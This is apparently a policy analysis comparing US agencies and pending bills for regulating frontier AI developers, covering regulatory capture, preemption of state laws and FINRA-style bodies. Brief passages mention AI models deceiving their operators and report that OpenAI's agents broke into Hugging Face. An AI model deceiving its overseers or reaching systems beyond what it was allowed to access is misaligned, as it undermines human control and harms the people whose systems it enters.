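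People have already moved between government and the AI industry in both directions. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what is now CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, to become a White House AI adviser. Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic and OpenAI, briefly ran CAISI in 2026. None of these moves proves that anyone skewed a decision to favor a company. If critics are right that Burns was removed because of hostility to Anthropic, his removal protected CAISI from one company's influence by giving the president more influence over it.

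In Katic's seed study, companies benefited while their future employees were still at the department. This suggests that a rule that only stopped former officials from lobbying their old colleagues would come too late. An AI regulator would do better to limit which jobs its staff can take when they leave and to keep recruits away from decisions about their former employers. But strict rules would shrink an already small pool of candidates, and an agency that hired nobody from the labs might have to accept whatever the labs told it.

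The companies also spend money on politics. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. That is a small sum for them, but their combined spending was more than half of CAISI's annual budget. Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political group that favors light regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI rules.

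This split among the developers offers some protection against capture, since an AI regulator would hear competing accounts from rivals who understand the technology, much as the FCC heard from both AT&T and MCI. But rivals can also agree, since every developer has reasons to keep its test results private and to avoid an order withdrawing its model. A company that supports strict rules may hope they will burden smaller competitors, which was Stigler's original point.

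State regulators are harder for a company to capture through influence in Washington. New York's AI office answers to the governor, so a developer with allies in the White House would still have to satisfy a regulator whose head the president can't dismiss. Federal preemption of New York's law would remove that check.

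## Which existing US agency could take the job?

Seven federal agencies could plausibly oversee frontier AI, as could an eighth office that has been proposed in bills but doesn't yet exist. The table compares all eight on six tests. The last two columns are judgments that another analyst might make differently.

| Candidate | Legal power over developers | Technical staff | Security clearances | Enforcement record | Competing mission | Likely capture |
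| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI | None | Skilled but few | Some | None | Helping the AI industry | High, because it needs developers' goodwill |
| BIS | Strong over exports, none at home | Few AI specialists | Yes | Large fines for illegal exports | Trade policy | Moderate |
| New Commerce office | Whatever Congress writes | None yet | None yet | None | Its department promotes US business | High at first |
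| Energy Department | None | Strong in nuclear science and computing | Yes, including nuclear secrets | Mostly against its own contractors | AI projects with the same companies | Moderate to high |
| FTC | Deceptive and unfair conduct | Mostly lawyers and economists | Few | Long, with large cases | The whole consumer economy | Low from industry, high from the White House |
| FCC | Almost none | Radio and network engineers | Few | Mixed | Spectrum and broadcasting | Moderate from industry, high from the White House |
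| CISA | None | Strong in cybersecurity, but shrinking | Yes | Slight | Voluntary partnerships with companies | Moderate |
| NSA | None | Excellent in cybersecurity | Yes | None | Spying | Low, but outsiders can't check |

Only the FTC and BIS have much power over developers now, and both would need someone else to examine a model.

### What the FTC could do tomorrow

The FTC regularly takes large technology companies to court. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay it $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy order. The FTC also oversees many industries, which on Macey's theory should make it harder for AI developers to capture.

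The FTC could act in one kind of frontier AI case, deception about safety practices, without a new law. California requires large developers to publish safety plans. If a developer's plan said it tested every model for dangerous biological capabilities, but the developer skipped the tests, the FTC could argue that it had deceived its customers.

The FTC's power doesn't extend to conduct that involves no customers. To call a practice unfair, the agency has to show that it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. A developer that lets a foreign government steal its model weights may not have injured any consumers yet. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first offence. It could fine Facebook because the company was already under an order.

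The FTC's recent decisions on AI have also followed the president's priorities. In 2024 it ordered the company Rytr to stop selling an AI tool that could write fake customer reviews. It canceled the order a year later, citing the Trump administration's AI plan. The cancellation was defensible, since the commissioners who dissented in 2024 had said nobody had shown that the tool deceived anyone. But it gave developers reason to think that an FTC order on AI may not last past the next election.

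### The FCC's claim over state AI laws

The FCC is a weak candidate to oversee frontier AI. It can act when someone uses AI in a phone call, and in 2024 it fined a political consultant $6 million over robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice. But its authority over calls doesn't extend to the model that produced the voice.

Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), has claimed a role in deciding who may regulate AI. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan asked the FCC to examine whether state AI rules interfered with its duties. That September, Carr said the FCC could step in if a state law effectively prohibited companies from deploying modern infrastructure. His wording resembles Section 253 of the Communications Act, which forbids states to prohibit, outright or in effect, a company from offering a telecommunications service, and lets the FCC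 override state rules that do so.

An AI model is a poor fit for Section 253, which covers telecommunications services. Telecommunications means carrying a user's information unchanged, and a chatbot responds to a question with new text. The Sixth Circuit has ruled that broadband isn't a telecommunications service, so it would also be strange if software that people reach over broadband qualified as one.

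The federal appeals court in Washington created a broader obstacle to the FCC overriding state AI laws in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019). When the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules, it also tried to stop states from writing their own. The court struck down that blanket ban, reasoning that an agency without authority to regulate a service generally can't stop states from regulating it. The FCC would therefore need some authority over AI models before it could override California's law on them, and Congress hasn't given it any.

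Carr would have a better case against a state law that restricted how phone companies use AI to route traffic or find faults, because such a law could affect telephone service itself. But the state laws on frontier developers deal with safety plans, audits and incident reports. Section 253 also lets states protect public safety and consumers if they treat competing companies alike.

The White House has separately asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* quotes the White House's argument that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. That is a reasonable argument for a federal law, but the request is awkward for Carr, because the administration would have less reason to ask Congress for preemption if the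 FCC could already provide it.

If a court did accept Carr's theory, the FCC could displace a state's requirement to report AI incidents without having staff who could assess the reports, which would leave an enforcement gap.

### Homeland Security and the NSA

The Homeland Security Department once ran a program much like the new state AI laws. From 2007, the department oversaw chemical plants that terrorists might attack or rob. Each high-risk plant wrote its own security plan, and the department checked the plan against federal standards and inspected the site. It could fine a plant or order it to close. CISA eventually took over the work.

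CISA's chemical security program had an expiry date, which Congress extended several times. In July 2023 a single senator blocked the next extension, and the program lapsed. CISA still employed people who understood chemical plants, but it could no longer require a plant to let them in. An AI law with an expiry date could lapse in the same way, after the regulator had spent years hiring.

CISA's bigger problem now is that it has lost a third of its staff, and the June 2026 executive order gave it more to do. According to Akin Gump, CISA's new tasks include helping to run the clearinghouse for software flaws and helping to decide whether existing federal grants could pay for AI tools that find such flaws. CISA also relies on companies to report attacks on their systems voluntarily, and they might report less if the agency could fine them over their models.

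The NSA has the best cybersecurity staff in the government, and under the June order it already decides which models count as "covered". Its staff can read any classified finding. AI developers would also find it hard to capture an agency that doesn't need their money or approval.

The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones, so it has a use for flaws that nobody has fixed. If it found that a new model was very good at discovering such flaws, it would have reason to want the model restricted while keeping a copy for itself. The agency has damaged trust in technical standards before. NIST adopted a method for generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted, then told people to stop using it in 2013 after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had built in a back door. Congress, the courts and the public would also find it difficult to correct a regulator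 that works in secret. The NSA is well suited to testing models' hacking ability for another agency, but not to deciding alone which products Americans may buy.

### Energy's secrets and Energy's partners

The Energy Department has a stronger claim, because scientists at its weapons laboratories, such as Los Alamos, know what a correct answer to a dangerous question about a nuclear bomb would look like. Most testers at AI companies and CAISI aren't allowed to know this, because US law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment anyone creates them. The department has been testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024, and it owns some of the world's fastest computers.

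Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed making such testing compulsory. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would create an evaluation program in the department. Every developer whose systems crossed a computing threshold would have to take part before putting a model on the market, whereas developers can refuse testing by CAISI.

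The Department of Energy's expertise covers some of the dangers of frontier AI better than others. Its warhead designers, for example, have no special insight into why a model deceives its operators. The department also has little experience regulating outside companies. It sets efficiency standards for household appliances, but most of its safety enforcement is against the contractors who run its own sites.

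The Energy Department has also become a partner of the companies it would test. Since November 2025 it has run the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI, and leading developers have signed up to help. It has offered federal land for AI data centers too. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1974 Congress gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Energy Department descends from the part that promoted nuclear power.

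Carrigan's research on the Minerals Management Service is reason to doubt that such a conflict always corrupts the work. The laboratory staff who tested models might have little to do with the officials who signed partnerships, but the Energy secretary would oversee both and decide how to respond when a partner's model failed a test. Congress could avoid that problem by requiring developers to submit models to Energy's laboratories for testing for nuclear risks and letting another agency decide whether a model may be released.

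### Six proposals, none of them law

Most of the proposals in Congress choose some part of the Commerce Department.

| Proposal | Host | Status at the start of December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House science committee's bill | CAISI, inside NIST | Committee approved it on June 25; not passed |
| Senator Todd Young's bill, S 3952 | NIST's AI center | Introduced in 2026; not passed |
| Great American AI Act | CAISI | Discussion draft, June 2026; its core became the FRONTIER Act |
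| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | A new Commerce under secretary | Introduced July 23; revised text expected |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Introduced in 2025; not passed |
| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework | NIST for standards; enforcer undecided | Principles only, with no bill text |

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

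### CAISI with money

Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the House science committee's bill, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft in June. It would make CAISI a serious agency, authorizing $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029, ten times its current funding. Other committees would still have to provide the money each year. CAISI could also charge fees to large developers and outside auditors, and spend that money without further approval from Congress.

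The hiring powers may matter more than the money. The Commerce secretary could appoint scientists and engineers outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's official salary, roughly $290,000. That is far below what a leading AI company pays but well above the usual federal ceiling. The draft also removes a limit of 15 on similar special appointments at NIST.

CAISI would license private auditors, called independent verification organizations. An auditor would check whether a developer had obeyed the law and whether its safety plan was good enough. CAISI would review the results and refer violations to the attorney general, who could seek fines of up to $1 million for each day a violation continued. CAISI would not impose the fines itself, which might help it stay on good terms with developers.

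Under the June draft, CAISI would still be both a testing laboratory and a licensing authority. The director's 27 lettered duties also include developing techniques for labeling AI-generated images, examining the supply chain for computer chips, and listing occupations that need training. A list this long invites the confusion over priorities that Carrigan and Poole describe. The center's stated purposes also include both speeding up the secure adoption of AI and reducing AI's risks to national security.

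A confidentiality clause shows how hard it is to combine the two roles. If a developer gave CAISI information about an activity, no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the activity. For example, the clause would make a developer more willing to share test results suggesting that its new model could help design a pathogen, but the government couldn't then rely on those results to restrict the model. Read literally, the clause might also protect some of the audit reports that CAISI is supposed to pass to the attorney general, and a developer's lawyers would probably argue that it did.

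CAISI's legal basis would also expire three years after the act became law. A new regulator could easily spend the first year hiring, and good engineers may not leave secure jobs for an office that could end as the chemical plant program did.

Critics objected to the draft for different reasons. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats as split between compromising with Republicans and seeking sweeping regulation.

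### An under secretary with an empty office

Seven weeks later, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has stronger rules than the June draft but a much weaker regulator. It doesn't mention CAISI and gives most of the work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post created in the act's list of definitions. The definition specifies only that the Commerce secretary appoints this person. The department's other under secretaries must be nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate.

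The bill authorizes no money for the office and gives it no special hiring powers. The office could charge fees only to cover the cost of handling certain disclosures. Yet the under secretary would have 180 days to write binding minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, rules for licensing auditors, and tests for when a developer has changed a model or plan enough to trigger new duties.

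That deadline looks unrealistic. The bill requires the ordinary federal procedure, in which an agency proposes a rule, takes public comments and then issues a final version. The White House can take up to 90 days to review an important rule before the agency proposes it, and another 90 before it becomes final. With a 30-day comment period, that makes 210 days, not counting the time to write the rule. The White House could review the rule faster, but someone would still have to find an under secretary and hire a staff. Ofcom needed 17 months for its first online safety duties, even with a staff already in place.

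If the under secretary missed the deadline, some of the act would still work. Large developers would have to publish safety plans and hire someone to audit their compliance within a year. But the deeper assessments of whether a plan is good enough need licensed auditors, and there would be none until the licensing rules existed.

The rules are more carefully designed than the office. The under secretary must revoke an auditor's licence if a model it verified turns out not to be safe enough, unless the auditor reported the weakness and the developer ignored its advice. This gives auditors a strong reason to be strict with the developers that pay them.

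To make a model "safe enough", a developer must reduce the risk of catastrophe until the model's expected benefits outweigh it. The June draft uses the same definition. Suppose a hypothetical model should bring benefits worth $50 billion and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. At a 6 percent chance, the expected loss is $60 billion and the model fails. But if officials put the benefits at $70 billion, the model passes even at 6 percent. An official in a department that promotes American business may be inclined towards the higher estimate, so the choice of host department could change the result even if everyone agreed about the danger.

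The bill's thresholds have two gaps. First, its duties on "large" developers apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years. A laboratory that spent many billions on a powerful model and sold nothing would be exempt. Second, the under secretary may raise the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If better methods let someone train an equally dangerous model with half that computation, the bill wouldn't cover it.

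The Commerce secretary would have the power to suspend or restrict a developer's activities in an emergency, according to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). This would give the department a much clearer legal basis for stopping a model than the export rules it used against Anthropic in June. It would also leave the decision with a cabinet member, who would have to consult the under secretary but would not have to follow the advice.

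Daniel Parshall, who directs the Canary Institute for AI Policy, was impressed by the speed of the work. Trahan's office quoted him saying that the revision had gaps closed and "new teeth added". But in *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* he calls it odd that the bill created a channel for employees to report incidents while dropping the June draft's whistleblower protection. Without it, an employee could report an incident and then lose their job. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objects to the missing protection.

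The FRONTIER Act's sponsors may have left out funding because they expected to provide it in a separate bill. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte (2026) presented the act as one part of the larger June package. But within two months Obernolte had backed three different plans for Commerce, with annual funding of $100 million, $20 million and nothing. If Congress passed only the unfunded plan, it would create a regulator with strong powers but no staff to use them.

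### The November revision

Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed head (Faisal 2026, *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*). That would fix the strangest feature of the July bill. To compete for engineers, the office would still need an appropriation and the hiring powers in the June draft.

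Congress would also have to decide whether to merge CAISI into the new office or keep it separate. A merger would give the office some experienced testers immediately, but developers might then share less with them unless the law required access. Keeping CAISI separate would leave two offices in one department competing for the same few people. Either way, CAISI had few experts to share. Paul Christiano, one of its best-known safety researchers, left in the summer of 2026, around the time its head resigned.

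BIS could supply the enforcement experience that CAISI lacks. In 2023 it fined the hard drive maker Seagate $300 million for illegal sales to the Chinese company Huawei. But its investigators look for forbidden exports, and they would be as new as anyone else to judging whether a safety plan is adequate.

### What happens to the state laws

The bills differ almost as much on preemption of state law as on which agency would host the regulator. According to a Q&A from Trahan's office, the state laws that the June draft would suspend include a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data and part of another on labeling AI-generated images. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft's wording could also displace the three state laws on frontier developers.

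The July bill covers fewer subjects. It would stop states from making their own rules on frontier developers' transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. But those are the main subjects of the three frontier laws, and Parshall notes that the sponsors' summary lists all three as laws the bill would displace. ARI opposes displacing them. The November revision is meant to keep stronger state laws in place, though the test for which laws are stronger won't be clear until the text is available.

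Preemption is much riskier when the federal office is weak. If Congress displaced New York's new AI office and gave its job to an under secretary with no staff, developers would have no regulator able to check their work. As with the boundary between the FCC and the FTC, it is safer to keep the old rules until the new regulator is working.

### Cantwell's plan for NIST

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would have NIST write enforceable standards for models that could cause a catastrophe. Under her framework, which the committee's Democrats published in October as *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), a developer couldn't release such a model until an independent audit had confirmed that it met the standards. This is stricter than any of the FRONTIER Act's requirements for safety plans,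 because a model would have to pass before anyone outside the company could use it.

It would also be a big change for NIST, whose standards for industry are mostly voluntary. When NIST investigates a building collapse, the law forbids anyone to use its report as evidence in a lawsuit, so that engineers will speak freely. Under James Q. Wilson's theory, an agency with that tradition would be reluctant to start enforcing rules.

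An aide to Sen. Maria Cantwell told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) that later negotiations would settle how to enforce the standards, possibly with civil or criminal penalties. The aide also suggested that government experts with national security knowledge could test whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside testers could check whether AI agents deceive their operators. This division fits existing expertise, but someone would still have to decide what to do when a model passed one set of tests and failed the other.

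Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, has said he would like "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety. John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, said he was working on an AI bill, and Cantwell was not part of the talks on the bill.

### Committees and the agencies they oversee

Every agency in the comparison answers to particular committees of Congress, which hold hearings on its work and write the laws that govern it. When Congress passes a bill choosing an agency to oversee AI, it therefore also decides which of its members will have the most influence over AI in later years.

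| Agency | Main House committee | Main Senate committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST, including CAISI | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| FTC and FCC | Energy and Commerce | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| BIS | Foreign Affairs | Banking |
| Energy Department | Energy and Commerce; Science for research; Armed Services for weapons | Energy and Natural Resources; Armed Services for weapons |
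| CISA | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| NSA | Intelligence; Armed Services | Intelligence; Armed Services |

The change from CAISI to an under secretary fits this pattern. Under the June draft, CAISI would report each year to the House science committee, which oversees NIST. The July bill instead has Congress's auditors report on the AI audit market to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, on which Trahan sits. The bill also adds the words "interstate or foreign commerce" to many definitions that lacked them in June, and House rules give Energy and Commerce general jurisdiction over such commerce. The House sent the bill to that committee first and to the science committee second (LegiScan, *US HB9925*).

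The host agency changed, and the overseeing committee changed with it, without any public finding that CAISI was the wrong agency. This doesn't prove that the sponsors moved the job to suit a committee. Congress's constitutional power to regulate most businesses rests on interstate commerce, so a drafter might add the phrase to protect the law in court. The sponsors may also have thought that CAISI was in too much trouble to take on the work.

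A bill that two committees share can also move slowly. In August Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was pressing for a committee vote in September. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, he wanted to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. By late November the sponsors were still revising the text. Faisal, citing The New York Times, blames both fights between committees over jurisdiction and the normal slowness of legislation.

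Some senators want to avoid those battles. In September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026). Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed one that could demand testimony and documents from AI executives. The idea became more urgent after Democrats won both houses in November. Senate Democrats were then debating how to pass AI rules quickly in the new Congress (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026).

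A Senate select committee could compare the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and the FTC without already overseeing one of them, and its members would have time to learn the subject. But the Senate would have to decide whether the committee could write bills or only investigate. If it could only investigate, a frontier AI bill would still go to the Commerce Committee, which Cantwell is in line to lead and which could start from her framework. If it could write bills, the existing committees would have to give up some jurisdiction, and they could spend the early months of 2027 fighting over that instead of debating AI.

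The Department of Homeland Security shows the risk of reorganizing agencies without reorganizing the congressional committees that oversee them. Congress created the department in 2002 by combining parts of many agencies, but most of the committees that had overseen those parts kept their jurisdiction. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that the department's leaders answered to 88 committees and subcommittees. A frontier AI office with a few dozen engineers could lose much of its staff time to hearings if Congress divided oversight the same way.

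## Would a new agency or an industry-funded body do better?

No existing federal agency has both the legal power to regulate AI developers and the engineers to test their models. Congress could create one that has both, or it could let the industry fund a private body that tests models and writes rules under government supervision. Former FCC chairmen Reed Hundt and Tom Wheeler favor a new agency. In the summer of 2026, the White House seriously considered the private body.

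### What Hundt and Wheeler took from the 1996 act

Hundt proposes an Artificial Intelligence Commission in *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (2026), a collection of essays edited by Mark Jamison. He would model it partly on the FCC as it was from 1993 to 1997, when he ran the agency and it carried out most of the 1996 Act.

The act's central bargain concerned the "Bells", the local telephone monopolies left over from the breakup of AT&T in 1984. They wanted to sell long-distance calls. The act let them do so if they first opened their local networks to competitors, including the long-distance companies.

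Hundt thinks the act was right to rely on competition instead of regulated monopolies, and to give the detailed work to an expert agency. The act required more than 100 rulemakings and other actions. The FCC finished them by May 1997, about fifteen months after President Clinton signed the act. Hundt estimates that this was two or three years earlier than the industry expected. He had asked Congress to write deadlines into the law, because lobbyists can easily slow down a commission with several members. He also replaced about a fifth of the staff and hired economists from Berkeley and Stanford.

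He is proudest of E-Rate, a program that connected schools and libraries to the internet. Congress let the FCC pay for it with a charge on telephone bills, so it didn't depend on annual appropriations, and the FCC set up a nonprofit company to run it. The education secretary had warned that a future Congress would end the program if the FCC or the Education Department ran it.

Hundt also admits failures. The long-distance companies never took much local business from the Bells. Section 230, the part of the act that protects websites from lawsuits over their users' posts, let social media companies escape responsibility for harm. He and his colleagues did not foresee how a few companies would come to dominate the internet, or how large the late-1990s stock market bubble would become.

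His account of the FCC's speed leaves out what happened to its most important rule, which set out the parts of their networks the Bells had to share. He counts a 1999 Supreme Court decision as a vindication, and the Court did uphold the FCC's authority over local competition, but it threw out that rule. An appeals court then rejected much of two later versions, and the FCC didn't settle on narrower rules until 2005. An AI commission could meet every deadline in its statute and still spend years defending its rules in court.

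The FCC was also 61 years old when Congress passed the act, so Hundt's success is better evidence for giving new powers to an established agency than for creating a new one. He replies, fairly, that the FCC was available for the internet and that no comparable agency is available for AI. But the commission he proposes would have to prevent a catastrophe and also deal with unemployment, electricity for data centers, competition with China, antitrust and the protection of children. An agency with so many tasks would probably suffer from the confusion over priorities that Carrigan and Poole describe.

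The act's age caused problems for Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017. His net neutrality rules depended on whether broadband fitted one of two definitions that Congress had written when most people used dial-up. But the act also lets the FCC stop applying rules that no longer make sense, a power called forbearance. Wheeler used it in 2015 to spare broadband companies most of the old telephone rules, including price regulation.

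In 2020 Tom Wheeler, Phil Verveer and Gene Kimmelman proposed a new agency for large digital platforms, and Wheeler has since made a similar argument about AI. He thinks traditional regulation, which gives companies detailed instructions, is too slow for digital technology. Under the 2020 plan, companies and outside experts would draft codes of conduct, and the agency would approve and enforce them. Industry's role in drafting the codes makes the plan somewhat like the industry-funded model, but with government enforcement.

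### The same act as a warning

Jamison, who proposed abolishing the FCC, reads the history of the 1996 act very differently. In his own essay, he argues that the act worked where it removed legal barriers to competition and failed where it tried to manage competition. The network-sharing rules led to years of lawsuits, while the internet and mobile phones erased the distinction between local and long-distance calls on which Congress had based the bargain. He expects an AI agency to repeat the mistake by writing rules that "freeze in time" an industry that would otherwise change quickly.

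Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, considers the act necessary but badly flawed. He thinks its greatest success was to leave the internet mostly alone while focusing its rules on older industries such as telephones and cable. He blames its failures on ambiguous wording and on separate rules for each old industry, which gave the FCC too much discretion. He doesn't want regulators to expand their reach over AI in the same way.

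Companies have invested more than $2 trillion in American communications since 1996. Hundt credits government strategy for the boom, while Jamison attributes it to less government interference. The evidence can't settle this dispute. John Mayo, an economist who contributed to the same collection, says the act's effects are hard to measure because the internet and mobile phones spread at the same time as it took effect.

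Network sharing has also worked better in other countries, including in Britain after Ofcom made BT's lines easier for rivals to use. The American rules may have failed because of how Congress and the FCC wrote them rather than because sharing can never work.

Jamison's argument is strongest against an agency that decides which companies may compete or how they must build their products. He describes competition as a process of discovery, in which companies try things and customers choose. That process depends on mistakes being survivable. If a telephone company backed the wrong technology, its investors lost money, but a developer that released a model able to help design a pathogen could harm people who never bought its products. A rule requiring developers to test for that ability wouldn't need to specify how they build models, though it could still favor large companies if the tests were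 expensive.

Hundt and Jamison agree that the act relied on categories that technology was already making obsolete. AI laws built on a computing threshold of 10^26 operations could have the same problem, because in ten years that threshold may be as dated as the idea of a long-distance call is now.

### Should every agency learn AI instead?

In its March 2026 recommendations for an AI law, the White House advised Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI and to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards.

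The usual argument against a new agency is that AI will soon be part of almost everything the government regulates. Aviation officials will have to understand AI in aircraft, and bank examiners will have to understand it in lending. Both had to learn about computers too, and no country has a separate department for those. If Congress concentrated the government's AI specialists in one new agency, the other agencies might never learn enough to do their own jobs.

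That is a good argument about the uses of AI, but it leaves open who should check a developer's security before anyone uses its model in an aircraft or a bank. The two approaches are also more compatible than they seem, because an agency for frontier developers could lend engineers to other regulators and share its test results with them. The agency and the other regulators would still compete for staff, since few AI specialists will work for a government salary.

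A new agency could also hire people specifically to oversee AI, and it would have no older mission to protect. According to Wilson's theory, its staff would want the work. The drawbacks include a fight in Congress over who would oversee the agency, new boundary disputes with existing agencies, and a long period after its creation when it could do little.

### How long does a new agency take?

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is a useful case because Congress created it recently, gave it strong powers and wanted it to start quickly. The dates below are milestones in its first years.

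| Date | Event | Months after the law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2010 | President Obama signs the law creating the bureau | 0 |
| July 2011 | The bureau takes over powers from existing agencies | 12 |
| January 2012 | Its first director, Richard Cordray, takes office | 17 |
| July 2012 | First enforcement action, against the bank Capital One | 24 |
| January 2013 | The bureau issues its main mortgage rule | 30 |
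| January 2014 | The mortgage rule takes effect | 42 |

If Congress created an AI agency in July 2027 and it kept to the same timetable, it would bring its first case in July 2029, and its first major rule would take effect in January 2031.

An AI agency could be faster or slower than that. The consumer bureau had large advantages. The Federal Reserve funded it, so it didn't have to wait for annual appropriations, and it took over experienced staff and existing rules from other regulators. An AI agency could take over only CAISI's small staff. But the bureau also lost several months because 44 Republican senators vowed to block any director until Congress changed its structure. Obama eventually appointed Cordray without a Senate vote. An AI agency with support from both parties might avoid such a delay. Congress could also write the first safety requirements into the statute, so that developers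 would have duties before the agency was ready to write its own rules.

Being new doesn't protect an agency for long, either. In February 2025, President Trump's acting head of the bureau told its staff to stop almost all work. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably do the same to an AI commission by replacing its members.

An industry-funded body isn't necessarily quicker than a new agency. In July 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects auditors under the SEC's supervision. The SEC declared it ready nine months later, and it began limited inspections of the largest firms in 2003. But it didn't discipline an auditor until May 2005, 34 months after the law passed, while the consumer bureau took 24 months to bring its first case. The PCAOB opened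 sooner than the bureau partly because the SEC had been running since 1934.

### How FINRA works

FINRA shows how a private body can regulate an industry with legal force. It oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms and about 630,000 people who work for them, and the firms pay for it through fees. Securities law requires almost every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join.

FINRA writes rules for its members, but the SEC normally has to approve them and can change existing ones. FINRA's staff examine firms and bring cases against those that break the rules. A firm that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. FINRA can fine firms or expel them from the industry, but it can't send anyone to prison.

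The FINRA model would need large changes to work for AI. FINRA mostly monitors how firms behave and has little role in approving new investment products, according to 凤凰网's *消息称扎克伯格与特朗普通话 反对建立全国AI监管机构* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's coverage. An AI body would have to judge products before their release. FINRA also has thousands of members, so no single firm provides much of its funding or has much say over its rules. A frontier AI body might have only five or ten members, so each could have much more influence over it.

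FINRA's record is also mixed. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without finding his fraud, which was in his investment advisory business. FINRA said that business was outside its jurisdiction. The SEC had jurisdiction but also missed the fraud, despite several detailed tips. Having both a private regulator and a public supervisor therefore didn't provide two effective checks.

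### The Hassabis and Bessent proposals

The idea of a FINRA for AI was circulating before the White House took it up. Thomas (2026) says in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that he proposed one in April and that Google proposed a version in June. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, published his own plan on July 14, according to a Lawfare podcast.

Hassabis wants a standards body with a board of independent technical experts, under federal oversight. The industry would pay for the body's staff and computing power, and the body would work with government agencies and the national laboratories to develop tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The process would be voluntary at first. Fortune (2026) called the idea politically astute, since the administration didn't want a licensing system and taxpayers wouldn't have to pay for the testing. The chief executives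 of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised it.

Days later, it emerged that Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, said that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. The plan was meant to satisfy Wall Street, which wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking, and AI companies, which wanted something more predictable than the sudden restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June. It was unclear which tests the body would run, who would fund it or what the SEC would do.

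The SEC's role in the plan was odd because, although the agency has more experience supervising private regulators than any other, its authority comes from securities law. Congress requires brokers to join FINRA, but no law requires AI developers to join a similar body, and an executive order alone couldn't make private companies join one.

### What happened to the plan

In mid-August, White House officials described the proposal to Trump and to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump then called Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in the week of August 17. A senior White House official said that Zuckerberg objected to the regulator. *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026) reports another account, that he didn't ask Trump to drop the proposal but wanted the regulator's appointees to share Trump's preference for light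 regulation. Zuckerberg had already argued publicly that delaying models by even a month would put America's lead over China at serious risk.

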